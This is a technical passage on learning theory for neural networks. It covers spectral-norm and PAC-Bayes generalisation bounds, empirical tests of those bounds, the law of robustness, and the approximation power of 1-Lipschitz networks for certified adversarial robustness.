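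error on new data ≤ error on the training data + a complexity term.

A generalisation bound has to hold for every network at once because the choice of network depends on the examples. Hoeffding's inequality, from the section on output size, covers only a network chosen in advance.

The complexity term depends on how well the class can fit noise. If each training input xᵢ is given a random sign zᵢ, +1 or −1, the Rademacher complexity of the class is the largest value of (1/N)·Σ zᵢf(xᵢ) over functions f in the class, averaged over all signs. For linear scores w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ M and inputs of length at most R, it equals M/N times the average length of Σ zᵢxᵢ. Because the signs are random, that average is at most √N·R, so the complexity is at most MR/√N, regardless of the number of weights. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) takes this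 result as the model for bounds on deep networks.

### Why a Lipschitz constant is not enough

Luo and colleagues describe the generalisation gap as proportional to the Rademacher complexity, and the complexity as proportional to the largest Lipschitz constant in the class. But the factor of proportionality can be very large. The cube that contains all CIFAR-10 images has 2³⁰⁷² corners, and any two are at least 1 apart. If each corner is assigned a value of +½ or −½, in any pattern, some function with Lipschitz constant 1 takes all of these values, because no two differ by more than 1. If the training inputs are different corners, such functions can therefore match every set of random signs, and the Rademacher complexity is at least ½ even with a trillion examples.

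The same example shows how large a cover of the class must be. A cover is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class lies within a chosen distance of one on the list. Two different patterns differ by 1 at some corner, so no function on the list can be closer than ½ to both. For any distance below ½, the list therefore needs at least one function per pattern, or 2 to the power 2³⁰⁷² functions. Bounds depend on the logarithm of this number, which is still exponential in the dimension.

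Real images fill only a tiny part of the cube, but a bound based on the Lipschitz constant alone does not reflect this. Networks of one architecture with bounded weights form a much smaller class than all Lipschitz functions. A cover of their weights gives a cover of the networks, provided that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the output.

### The effect of changing the weights

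Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, prove that this holds for ReLU networks without biases. Add a matrix U_k to each W_k, with ‖U_k‖ ≤ s_k/D. Let h_k and h′_k be the outputs of layer k before and after the change, and let Δ_k be the distance between them. Since

(W_k + U_k)h′_{k−1} − W_kh_{k−1} = (W_k + U_k)(h′_{k−1} − h_{k−1}) + U_kh_{k−1},

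and ReLU does not increase distances,

Δ_k ≤ (s_k + ‖U_k‖)·Δ_{k−1} + ‖U_k‖·R·s₁⋯s_{k−1}.

Dividing by R·s₁⋯s_k gives a simpler recursion for a_k = Δ_k/(R·s₁⋯s_k):

a_k ≤ (1 + 1/D)·a_{k−1} + ‖U_k‖/s_k.

Each relative change ‖U_k‖/s_k then grows by a factor of at most (1 + 1/D)^D < e on its way to the output, so

change in output ≤ e·R·s₁⋯s_D·(‖U₁‖/s₁ + … + ‖U_D‖/s_D).

This is the weight-perturbation lemma. With R = 1 and three layers of norm 2, changing every layer by 1% of its norm moves the output by at most e·8·0.03 ≈ 0.65. The bound tightens to 0.24 if the recursion uses the actual 1% change instead of the largest change permitted. The product of layer norms limits sensitivity to the weights as well as to the input.

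### Counting errors with a margin

A small change in the scores can alter a prediction when the margin is tiny, so the bounds below count a training example as an error unless the correct class scores higher than every other class by more than some γ > 0. Rescaling the scores changes every margin without changing any prediction, so the bounds also have to include the size of the weights. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound that divided by γ without also multiplying by the norms would be false, because enlarging the last layer could make the bound arbitrarily small.

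### Covering the layers one by one

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, build a finite list of networks such that every permitted network gives nearly the same outputs on the training data as some network on the list. Let ‖X‖ be the square root of Σ‖xᵢ‖², and let h be the largest number of inputs or outputs of any layer.

They start with a single matrix. Let b be the sum of the lengths of its rows, a quantity called the (2,1)-norm of its transpose. Up to scale, the matrix is a weighted average of matrices with only one nonzero entry. Draw q of these at random, with probabilities given by the weights, and average them. On the data, the expected squared error of this average is at most b²‖X‖²/q, so with q = b²‖X‖²/η² some draw comes within η. There are at most 2h² simple matrices to draw from, counting signs, and therefore at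 most (2h²)^q different averages. The logarithm of the size of the list is about

(b²‖X‖²/η²)·ln(2h²).

In a deep network, the data reaching layer k has norm at most ‖X‖·s₁⋯s_{k−1}, and an error made there grows by at most s_{k+1}⋯s_D before it reaches the output. If layer k may cause a share α_k of the total error η, it adds

(‖X‖²·(s₁⋯s_D)²/η²)·(b_k/s_k)²/α_k²·ln(2h²)

to the logarithm. Shares proportional to (b_k/s_k)^{2/3} minimise the sum over the layers. A standard integral over all values of η then turns the covering numbers into a bound on the Rademacher complexity. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every γ > 0 satisfy

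error on new data ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + Õ( ‖X‖·s₁⋯s_D·C/(γN) + √(ln(1/δ)/N) ),

where C = ( (b₁/s₁)^{2/3} + … + (b_D/s_D)^{2/3} )^{3/2}.

The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms. In the theorem, b_k can also measure the distance from W_k to a matrix chosen in advance, such as the identity in a residual network. Since ‖X‖ ≤ R√N, the main term is at most R·s₁⋯s_D·C/(γ√N), which has the same form as the linear bound with an extra factor C.

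The factor C can be large. When b_k is measured from zero, it is at least s_k, so C is at least D^{3/2}. For orthogonal h × h matrices, b_k/s_k reaches its maximum, h, and C = D^{3/2}·h. Certified networks that use orthogonal layers to keep the product of the s_k at 1 therefore have the largest possible C for their depth and width.

### Adding noise to the weights

Neyshabur and colleagues reach a similar bound by a PAC-Bayes argument. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the theorem concerns networks with random weights. Choose a distribution P over the weights before seeing the data, and a distribution Q afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error of a network drawn from Q exceeds its average training error by at most

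2·√( 2·(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2N/δ)) / (N − 1) ),

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P.

Let P be Gaussian noise around zero with standard deviation σ, and let Q be the same noise around the trained weights w. The divergence is then ‖w‖²/(2σ²), so more noise gives a smaller bound. The perturbation lemma limits how much noise the network can tolerate:

1. With probability at least ½, every noise matrix has spectral norm at most σ·√(2h·ln(4Dh)).
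2. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network gives them all the same spectral norm β without changing its function. By the lemma, the noise then changes the output by at most e·R·β^{D−1} times the sum of the norms of the noise matrices.
3. Choose σ to make this change at most γ/4. The difference between any two scores then changes by at most γ/2, so a training example with margin above γ keeps a margin above γ/2 under the noise. In the same way, a new example that the original network gets wrong has a margin of at most γ/2 under the noise.

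The third step transfers the guarantee from the noisy network to the original one. Since σ depends on β, which is unknown before training, Neyshabur and colleagues prove the bound for a grid of values of β and allow for the small probability of failure at each. The complexity term is of order

√( ( R²D²h·ln(Dh)·(s₁⋯s_D)²·Σ‖W_k‖_F²/s_k² + ln(DN/δ) ) / (γ²N) ).

Neyshabur and colleagues' proof is shorter than the covering argument, but they acknowledge that the final version of Bartlett and colleagues' bound is always at least as good, up to logarithmic factors. They also compare their bound with an older one that depends only on the number of weights and is of order √(D²h²/N). Even when R·s₁⋯s_D/γ is about 1, their bound is smaller only if ‖W_k‖_F is well below √(h/D)·s_k. Random and orthogonal matrices do not meet this condition. The norm-based bound improves on the older one only when the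 weights have some structure, such as low rank or many units that are nearly alike.

### Weakening the dependence on depth

An older argument bounds the Rademacher complexity of a depth-D network by peeling off one layer at a time. The network's complexity is at most that of its first D − 1 layers, multiplied by F_D, a bound on the Frobenius norm of the last layer, and by 2 for removing the ReLU. Repeating this step for all D layers introduces a factor of 2^D.

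Golowich and colleagues peel the layers inside an exponential. If Z is the best fit to the random signs, they bound the average of exp(λZ) instead of the average of Z. Each layer still contributes a factor of 2, but taking the logarithm at the end turns 2^D into D·ln 2. With the best choice of λ, the Rademacher complexity is at most

R·(√(2·ln 2·D) + 1)·F₁F₂⋯F_D/√N.

For 30 layers, the explicit depth factor falls from about a billion to 7.4. The bound still includes the product of Frobenius norms, which is 2³⁰ if each norm is 2.

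They also remove the explicit depth factor altogether, but the resulting bound shrinks like N^{−1/4} instead of N^{−1/2}. If the product of Frobenius norms is not much larger than the product of spectral norms, a very deep network must have a layer where the two norms almost agree. That layer is close to rank one, so nearly all the information passes through a single number. The rest of the network then acts as a Lipschitz function of one variable, and such functions are easy to cover.

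In *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, Sellke (2023) keeps the N^{−1/2} rate and replaces the depth factor with 15·√(r₀ + … + r_{D−1}), where r_k is the product of the ratios s/F over the first k layers and r₀ = 1. If every ratio is ½, the sum stays below 2 at any depth, and the new factor approaches about 21. Because of the constant 15, it is smaller than Golowich and colleagues' factor in this example only beyond about 295 layers.

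Spectral norms alone cannot give a size-independent bound. Golowich and colleagues prove that a class limited only by spectral norms can have a complexity proportional to √h, and that some product of norms is generally unavoidable. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a size-independent bound using the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the spectral norms of the others. But it builds on a result for a simpler class that needs a number of examples exponential in B²/ε², where B is the norm limit and ε is the permitted error.

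### The bound for a small network

Consider a classifier for MNIST with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs. Let every spectral norm be 2, let the incoming weights have length 0.5 for each hidden unit and 1 for each output, and scale the 60,000 training images to length at most 1. The row lengths add up to 50, 50 and 10, so

C = (25^{2/3} + 25^{2/3} + 5^{2/3})^{3/2} ≈ 89.6.

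Bartlett and colleagues also prove a version with explicit constants for norm limits fixed in advance. Its main term is

72·ln(2h)·ln N·‖X‖·s₁⋯s_D·C/(γN).

With γ = 1, this is about 17,000. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is called vacuous. Bringing this bound below 1 would take about 150 trillion images. Even without the factor 72 and the logarithms, the term is 2.9.

Golowich and colleagues' bound is much tighter for a two-class version with a single output whose incoming weights have length 2. The Frobenius norms are 5, 5 and 2, and the Rademacher complexity is at most 50·3.04/√60,000 ≈ 0.62. The error bound contains twice this value divided by γ, which is 1.24 here, so it is still vacuous. The term would fall to 1 with 92,000 images and to 0.1 with about 9 million.

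### Fixed maps and the norm of the data

A fixed linear map A before the network needs no cover, because training does not change it. It replaces each xᵢ with Axᵢ, so ‖X‖ becomes the norm of the mapped data, which is at most ‖A‖·‖X‖ and can be far smaller. For example, if A multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, ‖A‖ is 10. But if every input has the form (±0.01, ±1), A increases its length only from about 1.000 to 1.005. Directions that A sends to zero contribute nothing. A Lipschitz bound on a ball must still allow for inputs along the direction that A stretches most.

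Rescaling all inputs does not really change the main term, because the first layer's weights can absorb the factor. Subtracting a fixed reference image can reduce it. For example, measuring CIFAR-10 images from mid-grey instead of black halves the worst-case value of ‖X‖. A fixed matrix after the network multiplies the bound by its norm, or by less if it is merged with the last layer.

### Tests on trained networks

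A vacuous bound could still be useful if it ranked networks correctly. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with random ones. The network can fit random labels, but what it learns from them does not help it classify new images. The product of spectral norms rose and fell with the gap between test and training error, but it kept growing after the gap had levelled off. Dividing by the margin removed this growth.

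Bartlett and colleagues then divided each training image's margin by the main factors in the bound. These normalised margins were largest for MNIST, smaller for CIFAR-10 and much smaller for CIFAR-10 with random labels. CIFAR-100 looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, which they consider consistent with its high test error. These comparisons cover only one architecture and large differences in data difficulty.

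The bound was poor at comparing different networks on the same data. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tried three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and dropout. They trained the resulting 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to nearly the same training loss. Including repeats and networks trained on SVHN, they trained more than 10,000 in total. For each of over 40 measures, they computed Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the measure ranks every pair of networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps and −1 if it reverses every pair.

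| Measure | τ over all networks | τ when only depth changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bound based on the product of spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.908 |
| Distance of the weights from their initial values | −0.263 | 0.526 |
| Norm of all the weights | 0.073 | 0.330 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.934 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.824 |

The path norm combines the products of weights along all paths from input to output. Sharpness measures how small a change in the weights is enough to raise the training error. A τ of −0.537 means that in about 77% of pairs, the network with the larger spectral bound had the smaller generalisation gap. For each of the seven settings, the bound tended to rise as the gap fell. Adding layers made the bound much larger while the gap shrank.

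A measure that does well on average can still fail in some cases. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures derived from the same study and examined their worst cases. Each measure always predicted the wrong direction for at least one change of setting. This casts doubt on sharpness and path norms too, though some measures were fairly reliable on SVHN alone.

### Bounds that grow with more data

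More data should reduce a bound on the generalisation gap. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on subsets of N MNIST images, for various N. They updated the weights after every example and stopped once 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as N^{−0.43}, but the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to N, and the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as N^{0.68}. Doubling the data cut the test error by about 26% and raised the bounds by at least 60%. The bounds scaled better with N when each update used a larger batch of examples.

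Nagarajan and Kolter argue that the problem comes from uniform convergence, which both bounds rely on, and not just from these particular norms. Uniform convergence means that the training error is close to the true error for every network in the class at once. Their counterexample is a linear classifier whose inputs have a few informative coordinates and very many noise coordinates. One gradient step from zero gives weights that point in the right direction on the informative coordinates. On the noise coordinates, the weights equal the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label. The noise in a new example is almost perpendicular to that sum, so the test error is tiny.

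Reversing the noise in every training example while keeping the labels gives a data set that is exactly as likely as the original, yet the classifier gets every example in it wrong. A guarantee that covers this classifier on all typical data sets must therefore allow a difference of almost 1 between the classifier's error on the data set and its true error. This holds even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces and that have a tiny test error.

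They found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label, the network misclassified all of them. Its prediction stayed the same over a distance of 0.1 although the correct answer had changed. The network failed because it was too stable near the training data, and a robustness certificate there would not reveal this.

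The proof covers two-sided guarantees, including standard PAC-Bayes bounds. Nagarajan and Kolter note that it does not rule out such guarantees working for networks trained with explicit limits on the weights, such as weight decay. The problem may therefore not apply to the norm-limited networks in the section on training.

### Replies

One way to avoid multiplying worst-case norms is to measure slopes on the training data. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, use the largest hidden-layer output t and the largest norm κ of any Jacobian between two layers, both taken only over the training examples. These are usually far smaller than the product of norms. However, a uniform bound is harder to prove this way, because it needs a class of functions fixed in advance, and a network that is flat on the training data may be steep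 elsewhere.

They solve this by changing the loss. The new loss rises smoothly to 1, its maximum, wherever a hidden output or a Jacobian exceeds its limit. Nothing exceeds the limits on the training data, so the training loss stays the same. Everywhere else the new loss is at least as large as the old one, so a bound on it also bounds the true error. The new loss is also Lipschitz in every hidden layer, with a constant that is polynomial in the limits, so the covering argument applies.

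The bound requires smooth activations and grows polynomially with depth instead of exponentially. It is still large, because the simplified version contains D³κ²t multiplied by a sum of (2,1)-norms, and D³ alone is 4,096 for 16 layers. In Wei and Ma's experiments, penalising the Jacobians during training improved test accuracy. They also found that, for a 16-layer network, the product of hidden-layer size and Jacobian norm, divided by the margin, was far larger without batch normalisation.

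Than offers a theoretical explanation for why normalisation helps. A new generalisation bound uses local Lipschitz constants, so it can apply to networks that have no finite global one. Because normalisation layers shrink the constant exponentially, the bound is smaller for networks with many such layers. This again assumes that the inputs to these layers have large variance.

A better choice of noise can improve PAC-Bayes bounds. Neyshabur and colleagues add equal noise to every weight, so the most sensitive weights limit the noise for all of them. In *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) let the amount of noise vary by direction. They use a sensitivity matrix to describe how strongly the output reacts to each change in the weights, and choose the noise that minimises the divergence while the output stays within the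 margin. Different forms of the matrix suit fully connected, residual and convolutional networks. The resulting bounds include several earlier ones as special cases and are comparable to or tighter than the best known.

Some bounds do fall below 1. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed such PAC-Bayes bounds in 2017 by optimising the noise numerically, but their guarantee is for a network with random weights, not for the original. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, obtain values below 1 for ordinary networks with one hidden layer and more weights than training examples. Let v_j be the output weight of hidden unit j, w_j its incoming weights and w_j⁰ their initial values. For a single output, their bound depends on

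|v₁|·‖w₁ − w₁⁰‖ + … + |v_h|·‖w_h − w_h⁰‖,

where h is the number of hidden units. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the norm of v times the Frobenius distance of the first layer from its initial value. It is much smaller when the units that moved far have small output weights. The rest of the bound depends on the number of units mainly through a logarithm. The proof also covers activations other than ReLU, but not deeper networks, where products of norms do the most damage.

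### Error under attack

Bartlett and colleagues found that margins also predict sensitivity to noise. Uniform noise at scale 0.15 changed the predicted class for 5.86% of the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins, but for 0.04% of high-margin images. The relevant quantity against an attacker is the robust error, which is the probability that some change to the input of length at most ε makes the prediction wrong.

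*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) bounds the margin's Lipschitz constant by √2·L, where L is the product s₁⋯s_D. As in the robustness certificate, a lead of more than √2·L·ε rules out every permitted attack, so the robust error is at most the probability of a smaller lead. For norm limits fixed in advance, the covering proof works with this threshold in place of zero and gives

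robust error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most √2·L·ε + γ + the same complexity term as before.

The product L both raises the margin that each training example needs and multiplies the complexity term. Setting γ = L·g removes L from the main complexity term, which becomes R·C/(g√N), and an example then needs a normalised margin M/L above √2·ε + g. For a 1-Lipschitz network, a margin of √2·ε + g certifies a radius of ε + g/√2. High certified accuracy on the training data at a radius slightly larger than ε therefore implies robustness on new data, provided that N is large enough to outweigh C. For an ordinary deep network, L is so large that hardly any training example has the required margin, so the bound is vacuous however much data there is.

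The PAC-Bayes approach avoids that threshold by using the smallest margin an attacker can produce on each training example. Yi and colleagues note that several papers have extended the perturbation lemma to adversarial settings. In the Euclidean case, an attacked input has length at most R + ε, so the lemma holds with R + ε in place of R. For CIFAR-10 and ε = 36/255, this raises the complexity term by only about 0.25%. Any larger effect must come from γ, because attacks shrink the margins on the training data and a smaller γ increases the term. The direction of this effect is consistent with the LipNeXt results on CIFAR-10, where extra parameters helped at radius 36/255 and hurt at 108/255, but the bounds are too loose to predict its size.

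## How small the constant can be for a network that fits its data

Suppose a function F must give the score +1 to one input and −1 to another, and the two inputs are a distance 2r apart. The score changes by 2 over that distance, so the Lipschitz constant of F is at least 2/(2r) = 1/r, which is 10 for r = 0.1. The lower bound for reconstruction in the section on fixed linear maps came from the same comparison of two inputs. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* points out that if two training points of different classes lie very close together, any classifier with zero training error is steep near them.

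The value 10 depends on using ±1 as the target scores, because rescaling F changes its scores and its constant by the same factor. With two classes and a single score, the certified radius is |F(x)|/L. If the scores are m and −m′, then m + m′ ≤ 2rL, so the certified radii m/L and m′/L add up to at most 2r, whatever the scale. A lower bound on the constant is therefore informative only if the size of the target scores is fixed.

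### Distances between image classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured the ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in four datasets. One of them, Restricted ImageNet, contains images from some of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Smallest distance, test image to training image | Smallest distance, two training images | Usual attack size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
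| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

Every distance is more than twice the attack size, so the regions an attacker can reach from two images of different classes never overlap. The SVHN figures exclude three of the 73,257 training images, which were either duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. Restricted ImageNet needed a similar correction.

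For two classes X₊ and X₋ that are at least 2r apart, the paper gives an explicit score:

F(x) = (dist(x, X₋) − dist(x, X₊)) / (2r),

where dist is the distance to the nearest point of a set. Moving x by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so F has Lipschitz constant at most 1/r. On the data, F is at least 1 for one class and at most −1 for the other. The lower bound 1/r is therefore exact when the closest pair is 2r apart. For any two CIFAR-10 classes, r is at least 0.106, so a constant of 9.4 is enough to separate their training images with scores of ±1. For more than two classes, the paper computes the distance to each class and predicts the class with the smallest one.

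This proves that a smooth and accurate classifier exists, but the formula requires the full set of images that belong to each class. If the training images are used instead, the formula becomes nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new image the class of the closest training image. The table shows that no training image of a wrong class lies within 0.22 of a CIFAR-10 test image, but the closest training image of the right class may be no closer.

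Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, show that if some classifier is robust to ℓ∞ changes of size δ in d dimensions, then 37·⌈1/δ⌉^d training points are enough for the nearest-neighbour method to reach 99% accuracy under changes of size δ/2. For δ = 0.1 and the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, that is 37·10³⁰⁷² images. Fewer images may be enough, but the size of this bound shows that we can conclude little about learning from separation between classes alone.

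The measurements also come from curated datasets, which contain few images that could show either a cat or a dog. Trained networks are far less robust than the classifier in the proof. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images correctly classified 93.5% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed this gap for several methods, but the best accuracy on attacked test images was still only 52.3%.

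### The law of robustness

The two-point bound applies to every function, however complicated. A network with a limited number of parameters faces a stricter one. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that if a model with p parameters fits n noisy labels in dimension d to a mean squared error of at most σ² − η, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

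(η/σ)·√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the noise level, and η is how far below it the training error falls.

The first premise concerns the inputs. They must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

the probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

with a constant c that does not grow with d. In high dimensions, a smooth function is then almost constant over most of the data. With d = 3,072 and c = L = 1, it differs from its average by 0.1 or more with probability at most four in ten million. Points spread uniformly over the unit sphere satisfy the condition, as do Gaussian inputs with variance 1/d in each coordinate. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions, provided that they have few components relative to n.

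The law requires labels between −1 and 1 that are partly random even when the input is known. The noise level σ² is their average variance given the input, which is 1 if a fair coin decides whether each label is −1 or 1. Without noise the law would be false, because a linear model with d parameters and Lipschitz constant 1 can fit any number of labels that equal w·x for a vector w of length 1. The law also does not apply to a model whose training stops before its error drops below the noise level.

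Finally, the parameters may grow only polynomially with n and d, and a small change in them must change the output only slightly. The proof needs both conditions to replace the infinitely many models with a finite list, as the covering arguments in the previous section do.

The argument is simplest for coin-flip labels and a perfect fit. Let f be a function with constant L, chosen before the data are drawn. Its average differs from +1 or from −1 by at least 1, so by isoperimetry f takes that value with probability at most of order exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent. About half the examples have that label, and f matches all of them with probability at most of order exp(−nd/L²). For a list of N functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times this, which is negligible unless ln N is at least of order nd/L². For p parameters of limited size, ln N is roughly p times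 a logarithm, so L must be at least of order √(nd/p), ignoring the logarithm.

MNIST has n = 60,000 training images with d = 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. The expression √(nd/p) is 28 for a model with p = 60,000 parameters, 10 for one with 470,000 and 1 for one with 47 million. Fitting n labels usually takes about n parameters, so fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many.

These figures ignore the constants, which are large. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, proves an explicit version, (η/512)·√(nd/Q) for c = 1, where Q is p times a logarithm plus a small term. For η = 1, Q = n and the dimension of CIFAR-10, the bound is 0.11. On the unit sphere no two points are more than 2 apart, so labels of ±1 force a constant of at least 1. With Q = n, the explicit bound exceeds 1 only above 262,144 dimensions, more than a colour image of 224 ×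 224 pixels has. The law describes how the constant scales with n, d and p but does not give a usable number for a particular network.

The scaling is the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are almost always at least 1 apart. Bubeck and Sellke place a bump of height yᵢ on each training point xᵢ and let it fall to zero at distance 1. The sum of the bumps has n(d + 1) parameters and fits every label with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d. With fewer parameters, they first project the inputs onto p/n dimensions. This shrinks the distances by a factor of about √(nd/p), so the bumps become steeper by the same factor.

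### From the law to real networks

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments on MNIST by Aleksander Madry and coworkers, and call the comparison highly speculative. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows, so Bubeck and Sellke replace d with an effective dimension between 15 and 150. The law then requires between one and ten million parameters. The experiments measured accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks, whereas the law concerns training error and the Euclidean Lipschitz constant.

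For ImageNet, the same reasoning gave 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, about a hundred times more than robust networks had in 2021. That estimate is based on 14 million images. Using the roughly 1.3 million training images in the usual benchmark would lower it to between 10⁹ and 10¹⁰. The largest LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, falls in that range but still certifies fewer than half of the test images. This does not contradict the law, which gives the number of parameters that is necessary but not necessarily sufficient. Peter cites a stronger example from Bombari and coworkers (2023), who found that random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer, stay fragile at every size.

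For networks of depth D, Bubeck and Sellke's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is √(nd/(Dp)). The factor D, which seems to favour depth over width, comes from how large the product of layer norms can be. If that product grows only polynomially, the dependence on depth almost disappears, so networks trained to have a small product bound gain almost no advantage from depth under this law.

### Dropping the premises

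The lower bound of order √(nd/p) requires some limit on the weights. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter that fits at least three quarters of the random labels on up to 2^d/100 points on the sphere. Its Lipschitz constant is of order d^{3/2}, which is 1,000 for d = 100, while √(nd/p) would be about 10¹⁵ for the largest number of points. The parameter acts as an index into an enormous list of functions, and the activation has no known explicit formula.

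Networks with one hidden layer cannot do this, at least with ReLU activations. Shmalo (2026) proves in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* that with m hidden units and weights of any size, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order η·√(n/m), up to one logarithmic factor. Since such a network has about md parameters, this matches √(nd/p). Sébastien Bubeck, Yuanzhi Li and Dheeraj Nagaraj had conjectured the bound, without the logarithm, in 2021.

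Large weights do not help because each ReLU unit creates a kink along a flat surface, and kinks on different surfaces cannot cancel. The slopes on either side of a kink lie between −L and L, so they differ by at most 2L. After merging units that share a surface, the same function can therefore be written with bounded weights. The proof covers every piecewise-linear activation, but smooth activations allow large weights without creating kinks, and for them the conjecture remains open in general.

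Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, assume only that the inputs lie in a bounded region, and this weaker assumption gives a weaker law. According to Peter, their bound is of order η·√(n/p), without the factor √d. A second bound, of order η·n^{1/d}, holds for any number of parameters. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, n^{1/d} is 1.004 in 3,072 dimensions, but about 3 if the effective dimension is 10.

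Peter's own theorem allows inputs with heavier tails than isoperimetry does, such as independent Laplace-distributed coordinates. The bound does not weaken as long as Q is at most 61n. For much larger models it falls to order n√d/Q, which allows a constant of order 1 with about n√d parameters rather than requiring about nd. For some of these distributions no proof could avoid this weakening, though Peter shows this only when Q exceeds 2²⁸·n.

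Other extensions replace the squared error. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites one that covers common classification losses. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves a version for classifiers that uses the ratio of the Lipschitz constant to the average confidence instead of the constant alone. A classifier with far fewer than nd parameters can fit its training data, but then its scores change sharply with the input or its confidence is low.

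### What a constant of 1 costs in accuracy

Rescaling a network's scores does not change its predictions, so limiting its Lipschitz constant to 1 does not by itself reduce accuracy. *Pay attention to your loss* confirms this with a 1-Lipschitz network trained to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels, which can be fitted only by memorisation.

The paper attributes much of the poor reputation of these networks to the loss. Cross-entropy keeps falling as scores grow, but a 1-Lipschitz network, unlike an ordinary one, cannot always enlarge its scores. At the usual settings, training therefore produces larger margins on easy examples at the expense of accuracy on some difficult ones. Multiplying the scores by a large factor before applying the loss restores the emphasis on accuracy. With such tuning, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10 validation images. As the factor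 approaches zero, training maximises the average certified margin, and the paper shows that the resulting classifier can be little better than guessing even when the two classes do not overlap.

For a given decision boundary, the best 1-Lipschitz score is the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Its certificate at each point is the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. Brau and colleagues note that this function has slope 1 almost everywhere. A network that represents it must therefore preserve the gradient's length through every layer.

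*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that a ReLU network whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 cannot have a gradient of norm 1 almost everywhere unless the function it computes is linear. A ReLU layer shortens the gradient whenever a unit that would otherwise contribute to it is off. The theorem also covers any other activation that acts on each coordinate separately, never decreases and has slope at most 1. Such networks can still have curved decision boundaries, because an ordinary ReLU network can be rescaled to meet the norm limit without moving its boundary, but they reach the largest possible robustness certificates only when the boundary is flat.

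Sorting activations remove the obstacle. Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, on any closed and bounded set, as accurately as desired. The proof uses a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem with two requirements:

- whenever the class contains f and g, it also contains max(f, g) and min(f, g);
- for any two points x and y and any values a and b with |a − b| ≤ ‖x − y‖, some function in the class takes the value a at x and b at y.

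If a single network can compute f and g side by side, sorting the pair (f, g) gives their maximum and minimum, which meets the first requirement.

That step explains why the theorem does not limit spectral norms, since stacking two copies of a first-layer matrix multiplies its spectral norm by √2. The theorem instead requires each row of the first matrix to have Euclidean length at most 1, and the absolute values of the entries in each row of the later matrices to sum to at most 1. Stacking preserves both limits. The certified networks in the section on training mostly use orthogonal layers, which this theorem does not cover.

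Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, prove a similar result for residual networks built from layers of the form x − τWᵀσ(Wx + b), which include the convex potential layer. They use ReLU, so Anil and colleagues' negative result depends on how the layers use the activation. With W = (−1, 1)/√2, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer turns (f, g) into

(f + ReLU(g − f), g − ReLU(g − f)) = (max(f, g), min(f, g)).

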